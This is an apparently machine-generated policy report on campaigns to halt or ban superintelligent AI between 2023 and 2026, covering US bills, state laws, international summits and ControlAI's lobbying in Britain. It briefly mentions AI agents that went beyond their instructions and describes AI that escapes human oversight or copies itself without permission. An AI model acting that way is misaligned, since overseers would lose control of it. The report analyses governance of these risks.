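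*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives in Congress see the ban as a priority for Democrats who might run for president in 2028. Sanders said candidates had to start talking about it now. Some possible candidates had begun to make their own proposals, but those that attracted attention in September were for regulation rather than a ban. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered officials to speed up a law calling for independent oversight of AI companies.

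By November Casar was promoting a narrower proposal, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). He posted "Ban RSI" on X and told NPR's podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority for the next Congress and might win Republican votes. The idea overlaps with the speed limits that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that month, so it could have support from a leading AI company.

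A skinny bill would still need to define "recursive self-improvement". Reason found that the larger bill uses the term only once and does not define it, yet Casar pointed to that bill when asked how the ban would work. AI already writes much of the code at leading companies, with people directing it. Legislators would have to decide how much human involvement makes this practice legal and how inspectors could measure that involvement inside a company.

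In a Senate speech in early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a full ban, as Newsweek reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Any bill that the current Congress has not passed will expire when it ends in early January 2027, so both of his bills will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which should make hearings easier to get. But President Trump could veto any bill that passes, and supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

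### The state laws that passed

The states have done more than Congress, although their first effort failed. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

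Three later laws required less, at least at first. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes all three, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the audits in Illinois.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days |
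| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar rules, and annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these laws stops a company from training a more powerful model. The rule that came closest to a halt was a ban on releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature voted for this ban in the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act in December 2025 only after changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's SB 53. California's earlier bill also included the ban, but SB 53 does not.

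People worried about extinction helped write some of these measures. SB 1047 had three official sponsors: the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the extinction statement; Encode, a youth-led group; and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy. The last two also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project, another safety group. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed.

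Through these bills, the broad community that the halt campaign came from had a real influence on policy. But the sponsors asked for transparency and testing, and none of the bills would have paused development. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill. Wiener used their report when he wrote SB 53.

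### Whether demands for a halt helped moderate bills

The dates give little support to the idea that calls for a ban made the California and New York laws look reasonable by comparison. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, before the Superintelligence Statement and about six months before Sanders's first bill. New York's legislature had passed its bill that June. The pause letter and MIRI's campaign were already well known, but the more obvious comparison for SB 53 was SB 1047, the tougher bill Newsom had vetoed a year earlier.

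The association with extinction risk seems to have done California's SB 1047 some harm in 2024. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the bill on an illusion of existential risk spread by a few think tanks. Other critics used the Center for AI Safety's involvement to portray it as the work of a fringe, even though it would have let companies keep training models. The effect of these attacks is hard to judge because OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress also objected on practical grounds, and Newsom did not dismiss the risk of catastrophe in his veto message.

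A radical flank effect is more plausible in 2026. That July, Illinois's governor signed a law that went further than California by requiring audits. Sanders had proposed freezing data centers four months earlier, but the Hugging Face break-in also happened in July. In September, supporters of voluntary guidelines and of a "more measured approach" could present themselves as the sensible alternative to a ban with prison sentences. Legislators would have had reasons to act that month even without Sanders's bill, because Jacob Coxon's resignation and the company leaders' calls for a slowdown were widely reported. Separating these causes would require interviews with the legislators or a record of how they changed their positions.

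### Opposition from the White House and the industry

President Trump has opposed restrictions throughout. At the United Nations in September 2026, he repeated his objection to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that he would call the technology "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Halt advocates had spent years trying to make that word sound frightening.

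In 2025 House Republicans added a clause to the federal budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models" or AI systems. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off* attacked the clause as an attempt to take away the states' power to protect the public when Congress had done almost nothing. On 1 July the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

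The vote was a major defeat for opponents of AI regulation, but advocates of a halt were only a small part of the opposition. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties wanted to protect their own powers. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the final push to remove the clause, was most concerned about children and musicians. That December, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by himself, and New York has still opened registration for the companies its act covers.

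AI investors and executives have put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. The industry's spending produced few clear victories for it in the November midterms.

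The committee began with Bores, whose bill would not have halted AI development. This suggests that opponents of regulation saw a passable law on safety reports as a more urgent threat than a ban that could not pass. Moderate groups can therefore expect only limited protection from a radical flank.

The word "doomer" makes it easier to attack both groups at once. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no company had raced ahead of the others with AI that rapidly improved itself. Two months later he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for the rush of state laws. Anthropic was building some of the world's most powerful models and had never supported a ban. Using one label for both Anthropic and MIRI obscures what each wants, and it lets opponents of an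 audit law argue against predictions that AI will end the world instead of against audits.

The label may have become less effective by September 2026. By then Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were calling for slower development, and Steve Bannon attended the same conference on AI legislation as Sanders. Sacks responded by accusing the executives of seeking regulatory capture, a charge about their business interests rather than their pessimism. That charge would be harder to make against Sanders, because his bill would threaten the executives' companies with dissolution.

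## Diplomacy and parliaments outside the United States

By early December 2026, no national government had proposed a halt to advanced AI or a treaty limiting superintelligence. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned that AI might cause catastrophic harm, but governments left that warning out of the 2025 and 2026 summit texts. Halt advocates have had more success with individual legislators. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI got 125 legislators to sign a statement that mentions extinction. It then drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, but the government refused to support the bill.

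### What governments agreed at the summits

The extinction statement had some influence on the Bletchley summit. Rishi Sunak quoted it in full in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before the summit, and said that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely. He also told people not to lose sleep over this and said Britain would not rush to regulate.

Several people close to the statement helped the government prepare for the summit. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had called that April for slowing the race to "God-like AI", chaired the government's new AI taskforce. Yoshua Bengio sat on its advisory board. David Krueger, the Cambridge researcher who had suggested a one-sentence statement, advised on its research, and the Center for AI Safety was one of its first outside partners. The government was already discussing existential risk before the statement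 appeared, so these people probably influenced the summit's agenda more than the decision to hold it.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), signed by both the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through misuse or "unintended issues of control". Campaigners did not get extinction into the text. The declaration called for research, safety testing and more openness from companies, along with a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

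| Summit | Catastrophic risk | Loss of control | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Unintended issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | "Severe" risks | AI that evades human oversight or copies itself without permission | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
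| Paris, February 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | About 90 countries and organizations, including the US, UK and China |

None of these texts includes a pause. The closest commitment came at Seoul, where 16 companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and no government could enforce the promise. Campaigners could still use it to press companies, as PauseAI's British chapter did in its 2025 open letter about Google.

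Language about loss of control was strongest at Seoul, where ministers described particular behavior instead of "issues". It changed at Paris mostly for political reasons. France wanted to attract investment in AI, and India, the next host, wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits. The US government had also changed. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement. Britain also declined, but partly because it thought the statement did too little about national security.

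New evidence does not explain the softer language. Just before the Paris summit, Bengio and about a hundred other experts published a report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. It treated loss of control as a serious possibility on which researchers disagreed.

### What Bletchley left behind

The summit's two lasting products are the report and Britain's AI Safety Institute, which the government described to Parliament as the first in the world. Days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and not on bias or free speech.

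The institute gives the government its own source of information about the most advanced models. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told the House of Commons in September 2026 that the institute's testers had measured the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete. That length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most recent models had exceeded that trend. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, also listed the institute among the organizations whose AI agents had gone beyond their instructions that summer.

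But the institute, which halt advocates helped to create, depends on companies for early access to their models. It can tell ministers that a model is dangerous, which could be evidence for a halt, but it cannot stop anyone from training the model.

### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI began approaching British legislators in December 2024. It had no contacts in Parliament, and about three staff did most of the work. They emailed politicians to ask for a meeting, where they explained the risk of extinction and asked for a signature. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, including a briefing for the prime minister's office, and collected 125 signatures. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza), a favorable assessment by members of a group that ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also commented on the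 draft.

Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories therefore included about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

The statement they signed is four sentences long. In it, they note that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, paraphrasing the 2023 statement. They praise specialized AI, such as systems for science and medicine, for boosting growth and public services, but agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They then ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement does not call for a halt, and a legislator could sign it without personally believing that AI might cause extinction.

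Parliamentary action followed within a year or so, and the demands became stronger.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What its backers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | Lords debate led by Lord Fairfax, a Conservative | Steps to keep advanced AI safe and controllable |
| 29 January | Lords debate led by Lord Hunt, of Labour | An international moratorium on superintelligence |
| 18 March | Amendment to a cybersecurity bill | Emergency powers to shut down data centers or AI systems |
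| 8 September | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | A ban in Britain and a duty to seek a global one |
| 11 September | Letter from more than 70 members of both houses | Government support for the bill, and an international agreement |
| 19 November | Commons debate led by Ben Lake, of Plaid Cymru | Binding rules and limits on "runaway machine intelligence" |

ControlAI's part in several of these is well documented. Lord Hunt opened his debate by thanking the group for its support, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The group also helped the Labour MP Alex Sobel write the March amendment, which 11 others co-sponsored. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The Commons had not considered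 the amendment by early May.

Sources other than campaign groups also influenced legislators. Lord Fairfax, for example, based his question on a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. Some legislators may have trusted MI5 more than a campaign group.

### The British bill to ban superintelligence

Sobel introduced the September bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. This is the strongest example outside the United States of a lawmaker taking up the demand for a halt. The bill would make developing superintelligence a crime, punishable by large fines or prison, and would have officials monitor and restrict work leading to it.

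The bill defines superintelligence by the harm it could do rather than by its intelligence. A system would qualify if it could seriously damage British security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities responsible. A chatbot would probably not qualify just because it can lie, but the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in the US might cover it. The drawback is that officials would have to judge whether a system could overpower the authorities before anyone had safely tested it, which is presumably why the drafters added controls on earlier stages.

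A ban in Britain alone would achieve little. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could move the work abroad, and most of the leading companies are American or Chinese. The duty to seek a global ban therefore matters more than the domestic offenses. The signatories of the September letter wanted Britain to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to build "a coalition of the willing". The signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

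Bills like this one, which individual legislators introduce without government backing, very rarely become law. The government announced on the day Sobel presented the bill that it would not support a ban, but it was still "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

The British government's tone has changed more than its policy. In December 2025 Narayan said the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) reported a blunter warning from the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November 2026. Burnham has also called Britain "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation.

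Yet when Lord Goldsmith asked what the government was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligence, the government proposed nothing new in its answer of 28 September. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Foreign Office minister, Lord Wood, pointed to the AI Security Institute's work with its foreign counterparts and said that existing regulators would continue to oversee most AI where people use it. That approach would miss what the bill's supporters fear most, because a superintelligence could be dangerous before anyone put it to use.

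### Whether blunt briefings persuaded legislators

ControlAI's campaign is the closest thing to a field test of MIRI's view that campaigners should tell politicians plainly about extinction. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not yet backed the campaign when they met its staff later signed. If all 160 meetings had been with such politicians, that would account for about 78 signatures. The other signatories signed without a meeting, 5 to 10 of them after emails from ControlAI's subscribers.

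A group with no contacts won over nearly half of the politicians it met while speaking bluntly about extinction. The signatories came from several parties, and some went on to support an outright ban. This suggests that talk of extinction does not reliably put politicians off.

The signatures do not show that blunt warnings about extinction worked better than a milder approach would have. Politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. Nobody briefed a similar group on a milder topic, such as cyberattacks, and then made the same request. The request was also much milder than the briefing. It asked for regulation that the governing party had already promised, so it might have won many signatures whatever the staff said about extinction.

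Some leading supporters want things that have little to do with a halt. Just after the Hugging Face break-in, Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who speaks for the campaign, told Fortune that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in British AI (Ahmed 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). A government could do most of this while helping British companies build stronger models.

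The September letter is a better measure of support for a ban. More than 70 members of the two houses signed it, compared with the 93 who had signed the milder statement by May. The two groups may not overlap completely, but the small difference suggests that many legislators are willing to go beyond regulation. But they signed after a summer of accidents and three days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, so the briefings alone cannot explain their support.

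lgonza ranks ControlAI at or near the top of nine British campaigns for how fast it recruited legislators, depending on the comparison. At Westminster alone, it signed up about 70 legislators a year, against about 45 for Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill. But the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 members of the Commons in about a year, while ControlAI signed up about 35 members a year there. The People's Pledge had a popular cause and a friendly press, whereas almost nobody in Parliament had discussed superintelligence before ControlAI began.

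Backbenchers' signatures may also have little effect on ministers, who hear far more from the industry. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and their allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers meet companies for many reasons, so the figure does not prove that lobbying decided the policy, but it may help explain how a campaign could persuade dozens of backbenchers without changing the government's position.

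ControlAI has used the same method in Canada, where one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, credits this work with bringing about a series of parliamentary hearings. Krueger testified at them, as did campaigners from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. A group of Canadian legislators has since called on their government to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. Their statement defines superintelligence in the same words as Sobel's amendment, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. The matching wording shows that ControlAI influenced the text, but not whether it influenced the legislators' views.

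### Red lines, the United Nations and the European Union

In September 2025 the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced a call for international red lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do, or that people must never do with them. The organizers' examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that copy themselves without permission. A ban on superintelligence could be one of these red lines, but governments could accept several of the others without restricting the race to build it.

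Governments have not reached the agreement, and less than a month remains. Two days after the announcement, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". That objection was broad enough to cover any version of the agreement.

The UN General Assembly approved two new AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and other groups. The forum's meetings are planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members, including Bengio and Ressa, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

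Neither body can impose a halt. The panel's mandate is to summarize evidence without recommending policies, and it excludes military uses of AI. Its reports could eventually help settle whether there is a "broad scientific consensus" on safety, one of the two conditions in the Superintelligence Statement, though governments have not given it that job. The industry has also begun to put pressure on the UN. Technology executives urged it to act in September 2026, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

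The European Union has more legal power over AI companies than the UN does. In August 2026 WeMove Europe petitioned the EU to lead a temporary pause, but the European Commission has not proposed one. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed delaying some of the EU AI law's rules on high-risk uses.

The EU has a rule that partly resembles a pause. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess several severe risks, including loss of control, and may continue developing a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. As in the Seoul commitments, the company makes the judgment, but EU regulators can question it and fine companies that break the underlying law. Campaigning to tighten this rule might achieve more than requesting an emergency pause, although it would not satisfy people who think no company can make that judgment reliably.

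### Talks between the United States and China

Most treaty proposals depend on the United States and China. The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi went somewhat further in September 2026, when Xi visited the White House and they set up regular talks and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not superintelligence in the campaigners' sense. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's official version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation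 On AI* (2026), instead calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later described the agreement as covering any "major military operation". The agreement extends the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons and comes close to one of the proposed red lines, but it does not restrict companies from building more powerful AI.

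Before the trip, Bessent had said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. Bessent called that lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

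Through the incident channel, each country would report accidents after they happened, but would not give advance notice of dangerous training runs. MIRI's step-by-step plan for a treaty would have the two countries notify each other of large training runs before they negotiated limits, so the channel offers less than that plan, though an optimist could still see it as a first step. There is no sign that campaigners inspired it. The talks followed weeks of warnings from company leaders and politicians, and hotlines between rival powers date from the Cold War.

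Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariffs.
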